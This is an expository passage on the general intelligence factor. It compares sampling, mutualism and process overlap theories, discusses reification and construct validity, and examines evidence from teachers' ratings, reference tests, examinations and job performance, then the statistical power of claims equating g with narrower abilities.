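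Sampling and mutualism predict different results from better tests. Under sampling, the correlations would disappear if psychologists could measure Thomson's bonds one at a time. Under mutualism, they would remain even with better tests, because the abilities have become correlated during childhood. In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) consider this prediction a problem for mutualism, citing a review which found that very simple cognitive tasks correlate with g but not with one another, even in adults.

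### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway propose that mental processes interact while someone answers a test question. They divide these processes into specific ones, such as verbal or spatial, and executive ones, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress wrong responses. Many kinds of tests use the executive processes, so the tests in a battery share these much more than they share the specific processes.

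One of their examples is a number series that begins 2, 4, 8. Most people think of 16 at once, but the available answers are 9, 12, 14 and 20. A person has to suppress the doubling rule and notice that the differences grow by two, which gives 14. Psychologists would normally class this as a numerical item, though much of the difficulty lies in resisting 16. A puzzle made of shapes may also require people to suppress an obvious answer. No single executive process has to occur in every test, as the six skills at the start of this section illustrate.

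The theory departs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. For each domain that an item requires, such as executive or verbal, add up the following over the processes in that domain:

s = sum of [discrimination × (the person's level on the process − the item's difficulty)]

Discrimination here means how sharply success depends on the person's level. The probability of coping with a domain is eˢ/(1 + eˢ), and the probability of a correct answer is the product of these probabilities over all the domains. A strong process can therefore make up for a weak one within a domain but not across domains. The table shows the result for an item with an executive part and a verbal part.

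| | Verbal probability 0.5 | Verbal probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive probability 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Executive probability 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Better verbal skill adds 0.36 to the chance of success when the executive part is easy for the person, but only 0.12 when it is hard. Kovacs and Conway call this a bottleneck. Among people with weak executive processes, differences in specific skills matter less, so the tests should correlate more strongly. Kovacs and Conway use this to explain reports of a stronger general factor in groups with lower scores. However, van der Maas and colleagues had reviewed the same literature ten years earlier and found that the effect did not replicate consistently.

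In a later conference abstract, Kovacs and Conway report that scores simulated from their theory, with no unitary ability, fit a model with a general factor at the top. They accept that the theory is broadly a modern sampling theory, but it avoids some of the objections to Thomson's. A narrow test can load highly on the general factor if it makes heavy executive demands, and repeating digits backwards makes demands that repeating them forwards does not.

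The two theories also predict different results from brain scans. Under Thomson's model, a test's loading should rise with the number of active regions. Under process overlap theory, it should depend on how much the test engages particular regions, mainly in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain.

### Development, training, genetics and brain damage

Several models fit the correlations, so choosing between the models requires other evidence. Van Bork and colleagues complain that most research on general factors, including those of personality and mental illness, does not use such evidence. This research compares models that are almost indistinguishable statistically, so small chance differences in the data can lead researchers to very different theories.

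Mutualism has more implications for development than the other models. It predicts that abilities are nearly unrelated at first and that infants' scores are poor predictors of their later intelligence. Both predictions have support. Subtests correlate much less in infants of 7 and 12 months than in older children, and a classic 1949 study found essentially no correlation between scores in the first three years and scores at 18. But when van der Maas and colleagues simulated the ordinary g explanation, scores also became better predictors of later intelligence with age, because this pattern follows from the growth curve. The 1949 result is therefore not evidence for mutualism in particular.

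A more direct test is whether the general factor gets stronger during childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) estimates the factor's share of total scores (omega hierarchical) in 5,200 people aged two and a half to 90. That share rose only slightly until about age ten, and much or all of the rise may have come from differences in the number of subtests. The paper concludes that the data did not confirm mutualism, but stresses important limitations.

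Supporters of mutualism can reply that the correlations form before the age of two and a half. Van der Maas and colleagues showed that raising every weight from 0.05 to 0.065 gives a short early rise followed by a stable general factor. But with 16 abilities and equal weights, the final equation then implies adult correlations of about 0.99, far higher than those between real tests. The simple model cannot match both the early rise and the moderate adult correlations, though a version with uneven weights or test-specific skills might.

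Training experiments seem well suited to the question, because researchers can improve one ability and see whether others change. If practice improves only what is specific to one test, the one-factor model predicts no improvement on other tests, while mutualism predicts a little. Mutualism requires transfer between different domains, which Kovacs and Conway find somewhat implausible.

However, mutualism requires only a small amount of transfer. In the simulation with weights of 0.05, a lasting gain of one standard deviation in one ability would eventually raise each of the others by about 0.17 standard deviations. If training raised an ability by half a standard deviation, the gain on another test would be about 0.08, and a simple comparison of trained and untrained people would need more than 2,000 in each group to detect it reliably. A small training study that finds no transfer therefore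 provides little evidence about mutualism.

Genetic evidence is compatible with most of the models. Twin studies estimate the heritability of g (the share of its variance due to genetic differences) at 0.5 to 0.8. Van der Maas and colleagues show that separate, uncorrelated genetic influences on the limits would also make g highly heritable, so its heritability need not come from a single inherited quantity. Geneticists had by then found no single gene strongly related to g, which is consistent with this account.

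It is harder for mutualism to explain why tests with higher loadings also tend to be more heritable. The model reproduces this pattern only if the genetic influences on different limits correlate slightly, at between 0.01 and 0.09. The researchers admit that correlated limits go against the idea of the model, since they had used them to simulate the g explanation.

Brain damage gives the clearest evidence against some of the simpler views. Damage to one area can impair spatial ability but not verbal ability, and damage to another can do the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that this could not happen if people used one general ability for both kinds of test. The pattern is also evidence against Thomson's random sampling, which implies that damage should impair every ability to some extent.

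An advocate of g can reply that the damage affected only a specific ability. Kovacs and Conway acknowledge this reply but think that if specific abilities explain all such findings, little is left for a general ability to explain. In one study they cite, damage to certain prefrontal and parietal regions predicted a loss in fluid reasoning 6.5 times as large as the loss predicted by the same amount of damage elsewhere, and damage to each region contributed independently. This result fits a set of executive processes better than a single ability. Mutualism is also compatible with selective damage, because abilities that helped one another grow in childhood may work separately in an adult.

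The models could also each be partly right. Van der Maas and colleagues think a full explanation may need elements of g, sampling and mutualism. Kovacs and Conway suggest that mutualism may form clusters of similar abilities, while overlapping executive processes connect the clusters.

### The charge of reification

The best-known objection to treating g as a real thing is that doing so reifies it, or mistakes an abstraction for a concrete thing. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this objection in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accepted that mental tests correlate positively and that factor analysis can summarise the correlations, but he denied that the summary reveals a quantity in people's heads. He used Thurstone's rotations to argue that g was only one way of describing the data.

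He also pointed out that his age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese and the weight of his pet turtle had all risen over the same years. These would correlate strongly and give a large first component, even though they have no common cause. AI benchmark scores raise a similar worry because they tend to rise together with model size and release date.

Gould's example does not remove the need to explain the correlations among mental tests. His quantities correlate because they all changed over time, but people who score higher on one mental test tend to score higher on others even when everyone takes the tests in the same week.

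Jensen replied in 1982 that every science posits things it cannot observe directly, such as genes and gravitation, to explain what it does observe. He also denied that g was a mental process like perception or memory. Tredoux finds it unclear what is wrong with reification, and adds that Thomson would be more guilty of it, since he posited thousands of bonds in place of one g. Thomson was often more cautious than this suggests. In 1950 he wrote that the dispute would disappear if factors were only statistical coefficients, with perhaps no more reality than "an index of the cost of living", but he removed the passage from the next edition.

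Jensen's reply is a good defence of g as a hypothesis. But geneticists had evidence for genes beyond the patterns of inheritance that first suggested them, and g needs similar evidence from outside the correlation table. Gould's charge is still fair against anyone who treats a good fit to the correlations as that evidence, as Spearman nearly did in 1904 when he wrote that general intelligence "really exists".

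### Causes and indexes

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom and two colleagues turned this demand for a real cause into a definition of validity. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test scores. A thermometer is valid in this sense because changes in temperature cause changes in its reading. A correlation with another measure can be evidence of validity, but it does not make a test valid. For example, two clocks that run on separate batteries show the same time all day, although neither measures the other.

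Under this definition, an intelligence test is a valid measure of g only if people differ in g and those differences cause differences in their scores. The total of Thomson's bonds would not meet this condition, because two people can have the same total but very different bonds, and how a rise in the total affects their scores depends on which bonds improved. The sum of the limits in the mutualism model fails for the same reason.

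The definition concerns differences between people, which may have causes other than the processes each person uses. Kovacs and Conway illustrate this with a puzzle whose shapes come in three colours. Solving it requires colour vision, but where everyone sees colours well, colour vision explains none of the differences in scores. In a group with impaired colour vision, it might explain many of them. Conversely, if people who do well on vocabulary also do well at rotating shapes, that does not show that anyone uses the same ability for both. Jensen accepted this distinction and wrote that one could discover a process by observing one person but a factor only by observing several.

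If g does not cause the scores, it may be an index composed of them, just as socioeconomic status is an index calculated from income, education and occupation. A pay rise increases a person's socioeconomic status without increasing their education. Psychometricians call a variable formative if it is composed of its indicators and reflective if it causes them.

van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, conclude that g is an index with no causal role if mutualism is correct, and that looking for it in the genes or the brain would then be useless. Kovacs and Conway (2019) likewise redefine IQ as an index of specific abilities.

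When all the weights in the mutualism model are equal, each ability depends on the others only through their total. A person's overall level therefore affects how each ability develops, which qualifies the claim that the general factor has no causal role in this model. But that level consists entirely of the abilities, and nobody could change it without changing at least one of them.

Kovacs and Conway treat g as an index but specific abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, as real causes of test scores. Their evidence from brain damage partly supports this distinction, because damage can impair one specific ability and spare another. A good statistical fit does not support it, because the mutualism simulation with four groups produced group factors as readily as a general one, even though no verbal or spatial quantity caused them. A verbal factor therefore needs the same kind of independent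 evidence as g.

An index also has to meet a different standard from a measurement. Adding ten spatial tests to a battery may worsen its estimate of a common cause. If the score is an index, the same change produces a different index, and nobody can tell from the correlations which of the two is right. Compilers of a cost-of-living index choose and weight its contents according to what households buy, and the maker of an intelligence index likewise has to choose abilities and weights for a purpose, such as predicting success at school. Van der Maas and colleagues accept g as a summary for prediction, provided that nobody takes it for a single underlying quantity.

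## Checking the factor against ratings, reference tests and outcomes

Most of the outside evidence about general intelligence has come from teachers, older tests and people's later success. Alfred Binet used two outside standards, age and school standing, to build his scale.

### Age and teachers' judgments

Binet and Théodore Simon published their first scale in 1905 to identify children who needed special teaching. In the 1908 version they grouped the tasks by age. A task belonged to age eight if most eight-year-olds could do it and most younger children could not. The level a child reached was the child's mental age. The German psychologist William Stern later proposed dividing mental age by actual age. An eight-year-old who performs like a typical ten-year-old has a quotient of 10/8, or 125 after multiplying by 100.

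A child's age is not biased by anyone's opinion, but height and the number of adult teeth also increase with age. Cronbach and Meehl note that an item correlating at 0.95 with age among primary-school children would be suspect as a measure of intelligence. Age also cannot distinguish between two children born in the same week, and the scale was made because of differences between such children. Binet had to rely on the children's school performance and their teachers' opinions of them to assess those differences.

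Teachers' judgments and intelligence tests agree moderately well. *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities* (Machts, Kaiser and colleagues, 2016) combined 106 results from 33 studies. The judgments correlated at 0.50 with measures of intelligence, 0.36 with measures of giftedness and 0.34 with measures of creativity. Agreement was lower when the students had already been selected in some way, and when the teachers had no suitable group to compare them with.

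Teachers' judgments of schoolwork agree more closely with tests. Südkamp and colleagues reviewed 75 studies in 2012 and found a mean correlation of 0.63 and a median of 0.53 between teachers' judgments and achievement tests. *Teachers' judgment accuracy* (Kaufmann, 2024) added older and newer studies, for a total of 122 studies and almost 86,000 students. The average correlation was 0.58, or 0.65 after correction for measurement error.

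These reviews call the correlation between teachers' ratings and test scores the teacher's "accuracy", so they treat the test as the standard. In Binet's time, the same correlation would have counted as evidence for the test. Which measure researchers use as the standard depends on which one they already trust.

Machts and colleagues found a reason to doubt that teachers' judgments of intelligence mainly reflect intelligence. In a selection of the studies, these judgments correlated at 0.61 with academic achievement, which is higher than their correlation of 0.50 with intelligence tests. If intelligence and achievement tests correlate at 0.7, teachers who noticed only achievement would still give ratings that correlate at 0.61 × 0.7 = 0.43 with intelligence, which is most of the observed 0.50.

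### Halo effects and contaminated ratings

Raters also let their general opinion of a person affect how they judge particular traits, which psychologists call the halo effect. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike pointed it out in 1920. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) reports that he thought it unreasonable for ratings of a teacher's intelligence and voice quality to correlate at 0.63.

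A halo effect can produce a general factor by itself. Campbell and Fiske reprint data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, in which schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The six correlations among these ratings range from 0.63 to 0.78 and satisfy Spearman's tetrad equation almost exactly. Loadings of 0.85, 0.88, 0.74 and 0.89 on a single factor reproduce all six to within 0.01.

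Kelley and Krey also measured the four traits with a word-association test. The correlations between the rating and the test of the same trait were only 0.13, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.16. The association test was unreliable, but correcting for this raises the correlations to no more than 0.28, with the lowest at 0.18. Either the children were mostly reporting how much they liked one another, or the association test was a poor measure of character, or both. A single factor fits the ratings extremely well, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. Likewise, if one teacher rates pupils on memory, reasoning and vocabulary, the factor common to the ratings may be the teacher's general opinion of each pupil.

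A rating is no longer independent evidence if the rater has seen the test scores. Psychologists call this criterion contamination, and its effect can be large. Take a teacher whose own impressions correlate at 0.5 with a test. If the teacher looks up the scores and gives them the same weight as these impressions, the resulting ratings correlate with the test at

(0.5 + 1) / √(2 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.87

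Even if the teacher's impressions were unrelated to the test, the ratings would correlate with it at 1/√2 = 0.71. Contamination can also be indirect. A school may use test scores to choose pupils for an advanced class, and a teacher who has never seen the scores may then rate those pupils as bright because they are in that class.

Südkamp and colleagues found that teachers' judgments agreed better with tests when the teachers knew which measure the researchers would use for the comparison. Knowing the measure, though not the scores, lets a teacher answer a more precise question. But a teacher's prediction of performance on a particular test is weaker evidence that the test measures intelligence than a description of the pupil's intelligence made without the test in mind.

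### Judging a new test by an old one

Researchers can avoid ratings by comparing a new test with an established one, called a reference test. Spiker and McCandless proposed that if a new test predicts scores on an older one, evidence about what the older test predicts also applies to the new one. Cronbach and Meehl accept this only if the two tests correlate so highly that neither contains appreciable reliable variance that the other lacks.

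This condition is stricter than it may seem. Let x be the reference test, y the new test and z an outcome such as later earnings. If x and y correlate at 0.9, and x and z correlate at 0.4, the correlation between y and z has two parts:

- The part that runs through x is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.
- The new test has a remainder unrelated to x, with a variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and earnings have one with a variance of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. Depending on how these two remainders are related, they can add or subtract up to √(0.19 × 0.84) = 0.40.

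The new test's correlation with earnings can therefore be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.76. The table shows the range for other correlations between the two tests, with the reference test's correlation with earnings held at 0.4.

| Correlation between the two tests | Lowest possible correlation of the new test with earnings | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.37 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | −0.04 | 0.76 |
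| 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The extremes are unlikely, and the tests' reliabilities can rule many of them out. If both tests have a reliability of 0.90, measurement error alone explains why they correlate at 0.9 rather than 1, since 0.9 / √(0.90 × 0.90) = 1. Random error is unrelated to earnings, so the new test should correlate with earnings at about 0.4, as the old one does. If both tests are more reliable than this, the new test consistently measures something that the old one does not, and its correlation with earnings could differ from 0.4.

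Small differences can also accumulate when each new test is validated against the one before it. If each test correlates at 0.9 with its predecessor, every validation would look successful, but the third test may correlate with the first at only 0.62, and the fifth could correlate with it at −0.23. If the differences introduced at each step were unrelated to one another, the fifth test would correlate with the first at 0.9⁴ = 0.66.

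Even perfect agreement between a new test and a reference test would not establish what either one measures. If half of what the reference test measures is verbal ability, the same is true of a new test that agrees with it perfectly. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if the two tests disagree, the correlation does not show whether the fault lies in the new test, the reference test or the researcher's idea of the construct. The reference test therefore needs its own evidence, which has to come from something other than an even older test.

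### School examinations

Among later outcomes, school examinations provide the strongest evidence for g. In *Intelligence and educational achievement*, Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children who took the Cognitive Abilities Test at 11 and national examinations in 25 subjects at 16. The general factor from the ability test correlated at 0.81 with a general factor from the examinations, so the two factors shared about two thirds of their variance.

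The differences between subjects are more informative about the factor than the overall correlation is. The g factor measured at age 11 accounted for 58.6 per cent of the variance in mathematics results and 48 per cent in English, but only 18.1 per cent in art and design. We would expect roughly this pattern if g reflects reasoning and academic learning, but less so if it mainly reflects a general willingness to work hard, unless effort matters much less in art.

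The factor was also useful for predicting examination results. Of the pupils with average g at age 11, 58 per cent later got at least five passes at grades A* to C. The figure was 91 per cent for pupils one standard deviation higher and 16 per cent for those one standard deviation lower. But girls did better than boys in every subject except physics, despite having no advantage in g. Examination results must therefore depend on other things as well, so they are not simply a later measurement of the same g.

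School examinations are also less independent of ability tests than the five-year gap suggests, because in both, pupils read questions and write answers within a time limit. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as the two ends of a continuum, from agreement between very similar ways of measuring the same trait to agreement between very different ways. By this standard, the correlation of 0.81 is considerably better evidence than a repeat of the same test, but weaker evidence than an equal correlation with how well people solve problems at work.

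### Job performance

Job performance provides weaker evidence for the general factor than psychologists long believed. In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter estimated that general mental ability tests correlate at 0.51 with job performance, and this became the standard figure. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reduced the estimate to 0.31. The estimated shared variance therefore fell from about 26 per cent to about 10 per cent.

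Much of the disagreement is about range restriction. If an employer hires only the applicants with the highest test scores, scores vary less among employees than among applicants. The test then correlates less strongly with performance among employees than it would have among all applicants, so researchers correct the correlation upwards. If the observed correlation is 0.30, the usual correction raises it to 0.43 when the standard deviation of employees' scores is two thirds of the applicants', but only to 0.33 when it is nine tenths.

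Many studies tested people who already had their jobs and had usually been hired for reasons other than their test scores. Their scores therefore probably varied only a little less than those of applicants. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had corrected these studies as if employers had selected people by test score, and so had produced estimates that were too high. The observed correlations were always fairly low, so the dispute is about how to correct them.

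Most studies of job performance use supervisors' ratings, which have the same problems with halo effects as teachers' ratings. A supervisor may also know that someone did well in the selection tests. Both estimates correct for disagreement between supervisors, but this cannot remove a bias that supervisors share.

### Prediction without identification

Neither 0.51 nor 0.31 shows that the tests measure intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl observe that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the score on a block test predicts something the employer wants. In the same review, Sackett and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.42 between structured interviews and job performance. That correlation is a good reason to use such interviews, but it does not show that they measure intelligence better than intelligence tests do.

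A factor can predict an outcome for several reasons. If a general factor reflected persistence or familiarity with written tests, it would also predict examination results. A larger study of the same outcome would measure the correlation more precisely, but it would not show which explanation is correct. To distinguish between them, researchers need a variable for which the explanations imply different results.

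Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an invented test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology examination. If the researcher only wants to predict sweating, the correlation is all the evidence needed. But if the researcher claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone can reply that it measures academic ambition, because failing would also upset ambitious students.

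More evidence can then distinguish anxiety from ambition. Suppose the test also correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how much a painful electric shock disrupts people's thinking, but negligibly with social class and career goals. An ambitious person should have high career goals and has no particular reason to think badly after a shock, so the negligible correlations favour anxiety as much as the large ones do.

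### Eysenck's criterion analysis

In 1950, Hans Eysenck proposed using an outside criterion to choose the factor itself, a method he called criterion analysis. It begins with two groups that should differ on the proposed factor. Eysenck compared people diagnosed as neurotic with people who were not, because he thought neurosis was the far end of a dimension on which everyone differs.

If the two groups differ only on that factor, the difference between them on each test should be proportional to the test's loading. A test that loads 0.8 should show a difference four times as large as a test that loads 0.2. Eysenck therefore analysed the tests within the normal group and rotated the factors until one matched the pattern of group differences as closely as possible. Combining the groups at this stage would itself have created correlations among the tests, because the groups had different averages.

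Comparing group differences with factor loadings gives a possible answer to Thurstone's problem of choosing among rotations that fit equally well. In the earlier example with two verbal and two spatial tests, the correlations allow either a general factor that loads 0.71 on all four tests or a verbal factor that loads 0.80 on the verbal tests and 0.20 on the spatial ones. If two groups differ by half a standard deviation on every test, the differences are proportional to the general factor's loadings. If they differ by 0.8 standard deviations on the verbal tests and 0.2 on the spatial tests, the differences are proportional to the verbal factor's loadings. Differences of 0.8 on one verbal test and 0.1 on the other would match no rotation, so the hypothesis would fail. Cronbach and Meehl credit Eysenck with showing that researchers could use factor analysis to test hypotheses about constructs.

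The name of the resulting factor still depends on the groups. Psychiatrists can misdiagnose people, and patients may differ from others in education or medication as well as in neuroticism. Similarly, comparing pupils who repeat a year with their former classmates could pick out a general factor, but that factor might partly reflect illness and missed lessons.

Eysenck later asked for much more than a match with two groups. van Kampen (2009), in *Personality and Psychopathology*, reports that Eysenck came to consider factor analysis alone too narrow a base for a model of personality. He wanted a theory that connected a factor to genes and physiology and predicted how people would behave, first in experiments and then in ordinary life.

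Eysenck's psychoticism factor shows why a factor's name needs this kind of testing. He intended it to represent a predisposition to psychosis, but according to critics whom van Kampen cites, his scales for it were much more strongly related to psychopathy, drug addiction and criminality. Other psychologists found that agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated negatively with psychoticism. Eysenck could treat them as parts of one basic trait, while his opponents could treat psychoticism as an artificial mixture of two. He accepted that the correlations did not settle this. Van Kampen agrees with Eysenck that a factor needs a tested theory, but thinks the theory of psychoticism failed and replaces the factor with three others.

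### A construct and its relations

Cronbach and Meehl gave up the search for a single criterion and held that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connects it to other constructs and to observable things. They called this a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. For intelligence, the network might include claims about how fast people learn, how their scores change during childhood, and which kinds of brain damage lower them. At least some of the claims have to concern observable things so that the network can be tested.

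Cronbach and Meehl's most detailed example is a personality scale built by comparing patients diagnosed as psychopathic with other people. Later studies found higher scores among professional actors, hunters who had carelessly shot someone, and high-school students whose classmates considered them irresponsible. Supervisors saw high-scoring nurses as not shy and unafraid of mental patients. No brief description of behaviour covers all these groups, and it would be absurd to define the trait by any one of them. Yet Cronbach and Meehl write that clinicians who knew the scale would readily have guessed all the results, so these clinicians had a rough but useful idea of what it measured.

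Successful predictions of varied behaviour are harder to explain without a general factor than many successful predictions of similar behaviour. For example, a general factor that predicted results in 25 examinations, how quickly recruits learned a new machine, and how well elderly people managed their medicines would have more support than one that predicted results in 100 written examinations.

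Experiments can also show whether a change in the score reflects a change in the attribute. Cronbach and Meehl describe Gulliksen's distinction between two results of coaching. If the coaching raises both the test scores and the pupils' intellectual performance at school, the test remains a valid measure of that performance. If it raises only the test scores, the test has poor validity. A correlation calculated before the coaching could be the same in both cases.

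All this evidence seldom gives a single figure for validity, but it can set limits on it. Cronbach and Meehl consider a supposed test of creativity, which they define as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40² = 16 per cent of its reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If it correlates at 0.60 with success on a practical problem that requires some creativity, one can tentatively attribute at least 0.60² = 36 per cent of the variance to creativity. Creativity would then account for between 36 and 84 per cent. The lower limit is less secure because the test and the problem might share something other than creativity, such as familiarity with tools.

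In *Objective Tests as Instruments of Psychological Theory*, Jane Loevinger (1957) combined internal and external evidence in one scheme. She argued that, from a scientific point of view, construct validity is the whole of validity, and she divided it into three parts. The substantive part concerns the content of the items, the structural part concerns the relations among them, and the external part concerns their relations to other measures. The structural part requires the items to be related to one another about as closely as other signs of the trait are. On this view, one strong general factor supports a test of general intelligence only if intelligence shows a similar unity outside the test.

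### When the test overrules the teacher

People can also come to trust a test more than the criterion that first supported it. Cronbach and Meehl call this the "bootstraps" effect and compare it to the history of the thermometer. People first thought of temperature because some objects felt hotter than others. They then found that a column of mercury generally rose when things felt hotter, that different observers agreed about its height, and that it gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. Physicists eventually used the kinetic theory of heat to explain why mercury expands. People now trust the thermometer over touch, even when a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature.

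They think something similar happened to Binet's scale, which first won acceptance because its scores agreed with teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would accept the score, provided the test had been given correctly, and would then ask whether the child's personality or study habits had affected the schoolwork or misled the teachers.

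The comparison only partly supports this preference. Like the thermometer, intelligence tests give more consistent results than one person's impression, and they predict outcomes that were not used to construct them. Teachers' judgments of intelligence also follow achievement more closely than they follow intelligence test scores, which is a reason to distrust the judgments when they conflict with the tests. But no theory of intelligence is as well established as the kinetic theory, and the rival explanations of the general factor imply different meanings for a high score.

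Unlike Spearman in 1904, Cronbach and Meehl allow that the teachers could be right, because they hold that repeated failures of prediction undermine a test. Researchers could follow pupils whom the test and the teachers ranked very differently. If the pupils the teachers ranked higher regularly did better at learning new and difficult things, including outside school, it would be hard to keep trusting the test over the teachers.

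### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske turned part of this programme into a procedure. They required different measures of the same trait to agree (convergent validity) and measures of different traits to be distinguishable (discriminant validity). To check both, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations into one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

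Here is an invented matrix for intelligence and persistence, each measured by a test and by a teacher's rating. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Intelligence test | Persistence test | Intelligence rating | Persistence rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence test | (0.90) | | | |
| Persistence test | 0.20 | (0.80) | | |
| Intelligence rating | 0.40 | 0.07 | (0.80) | |
| Persistence rating | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.54 | (0.80) |

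Campbell and Fiske look for four things in such a matrix:

- Two methods should agree about the same trait. The correlations here are 0.40 for intelligence and 0.35 for persistence, which are large enough to be worth examining further.
- These correlations should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods. They are, since the latter are only 0.07 and 0.08.
- They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The tests pass, at 0.20, but the ratings fail, at 0.54. The teacher's two ratings agree with each other more than either agrees with the test of its own trait.
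- The traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods are used. Checking this requires at least three traits, because two traits have only one correlation between them in each part of the table.

The matrix also gives a rough idea of the size of the halo. Intelligence and persistence correlate at 0.54 when the same teacher rates both, but at only about 0.08 when they are measured by different methods, so most of the 0.54 seems to come from how the teacher rates.

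If the 0.07 and 0.08 were instead 0.36 and 0.38, the intelligence test would still correlate at 0.40 with the intelligence rating, but almost as highly with the persistence rating. The agreement between test and teacher would then give little reason to call the shared attribute intelligence. A researcher who had collected only the two measures of intelligence would find 0.40 in both cases and could not tell the two cases apart.

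In 1936, Robert Thorndike studied a test of social intelligence alongside one of "mental alertness", an ordinary test of intellectual ability. Campbell and Fiske grouped three subtests from each by type of task: memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The three social subtests, which covered names and faces, humour and recognising mental states, had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another. Their average correlation with mental alertness subtests that used a different type of task was 0.33. The social subtests therefore had no more in common with one another than with a test of something else, so the data did not support social intelligence as a separate trait.

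Whether a variable counts as a trait or a method depends on the researcher's purpose. Campbell and Fiske rearranged the same correlations to treat memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and social and abstract content as the methods. Comprehension and vocabulary then showed some validity as distinct abilities, but memory did not.

The choice of comparison traits matters especially for a general factor. The theory already predicts that the factor will correlate positively with every mental ability, so a high correlation with vocabulary or spatial reasoning cannot count against it. Discriminant evidence has to come from attributes other than intelligence that could raise scores across a whole battery, such as persistence, calmness during tests or practice at taking them. The measures also have to use different methods, because if all of them are timed written tests, skill at taking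 such tests will affect every correlation in the matrix and can be mistaken for a trait.

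## Claims that the general factor is the same as a narrower ability

Some psychologists have tried to settle what g is by equating it with a narrower ability. Their evidence is a correlation of 1, or very close to 1, between g and the factor for that ability in the same test battery. Spearman made this claim about sensory discrimination in 1904. Later researchers have made it mostly about fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and working memory.

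*The Issue of Power in the Identification of "g" with Lower-Order Factors* (Matzke, Dolan and Molenaar, 2010) lists studies in which g correlated perfectly with fluid reasoning, nonverbal reasoning, perceptual reasoning, verbal and mathematical ability, or working memory. These results cannot all hold in one population unless the abilities are perfectly correlated with one another. But if two abilities each correlate with g at 0.95 instead of 1, their correlation with each other can be as low as 2 × 0.95² − 1, or about 0.8, so they need not be the same ability.

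### How a hierarchical model gives a correlation of 1

In a hierarchical model, the tests load on group factors and the group factors load on g. Suppose that a battery has a reasoning, a verbal and a spatial factor, and that every test loads 0.7 on its own group factor. If reasoning tests correlate with verbal tests at 0.39, the reasoning and verbal factors correlate at 0.39 / (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.80. Suppose that the same calculation gives 0.60 for reasoning and spatial, and 0.48 for verbal and spatial. The reasoning factor's loading on g then follows from the formula that gave the loadings of Spearman's five tests:

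√(0.80 × 0.60 / 0.48) = 1.00

This calculation doesn't compare the reasoning factor with any separate measure of g. The result depends partly on how strongly the other two factors correlate. If the verbal and spatial factors correlated at 0.60 instead of 0.48, the reasoning factor would load only 0.89 on g, even though its correlations with them had not changed.

A loading of 1 means that g explains all the variance in the reasoning factor, so the reasoning tests share nothing except g. An analyst could remove the reasoning factor, let its tests load directly on g, and reproduce the correlations equally well.

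To test whether the loading is 1, researchers fit the model twice, once estimating the variance of the remainder and once fixing it at zero. Fixing it makes the fit worse, and the chi-square statistic measures by how much. If chi-square increases by more than 3.84, researchers usually reject a loading of 1. Matzke and colleagues use a lower threshold, 2.71, because a variance cannot be negative, which makes the usual threshold too strict.

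### How often the test misses a difference

A small sample makes this claim easier to support, unlike most research claims, because the claim stands whenever the test fails to reject a loading of 1. Matzke and colleagues therefore calculated the test's power, the probability that it will reject a loading of 1 when the true loading is lower.

One of their models has five group factors with three tests each, and a group factor accounts for an average of 32 per cent of a test's variance. If one of the group factors correlates with g at 0.95 and 200 people take the tests, fixing the correlation at 1 raises chi-square by an average of only 0.67 more than chance alone would. The power is 0.21, so about four out of five such studies would fail to detect that the correlation is below 1.

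The increase is proportional to the number of people tested. A power of 0.80, which researchers generally consider adequate, requires an increase of 6.18. The study would therefore need 200 × 6.18 / 0.67 people, or about 1,850. The table compares this battery with one whose group factors account, on average, for 68 per cent of a test's variance.

| True correlation with g | Power with 200 people (32 per cent) | People needed for a power of 0.80 (32 per cent) | Power with 200 people (68 per cent) | People needed for a power of 0.80 (68 per cent) |
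|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 1,846 | 0.87 | 160 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 509 | 1.00 | 46 |
| 0.85 | 0.74 | 237 | 1.00 | 23 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 146 | 1.00 | 16 |

Better tests help far more than a moderately larger sample. The subtests of the Wechsler children's scale average about 44 per cent, which is closer to the figure for the weaker battery.

Matzke and colleagues also reconstructed 14 models from five publications that had reported a perfect or nearly perfect correlation. They usually assumed that the true correlation was 0.95. In 11 of the 14 models, the power to detect a difference from 1 was below 0.30. The studies would probably have failed to reject a correlation of 1 even if the true figure was 0.95, though this does not show that the reported correlations were wrong.

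### Fluid reasoning

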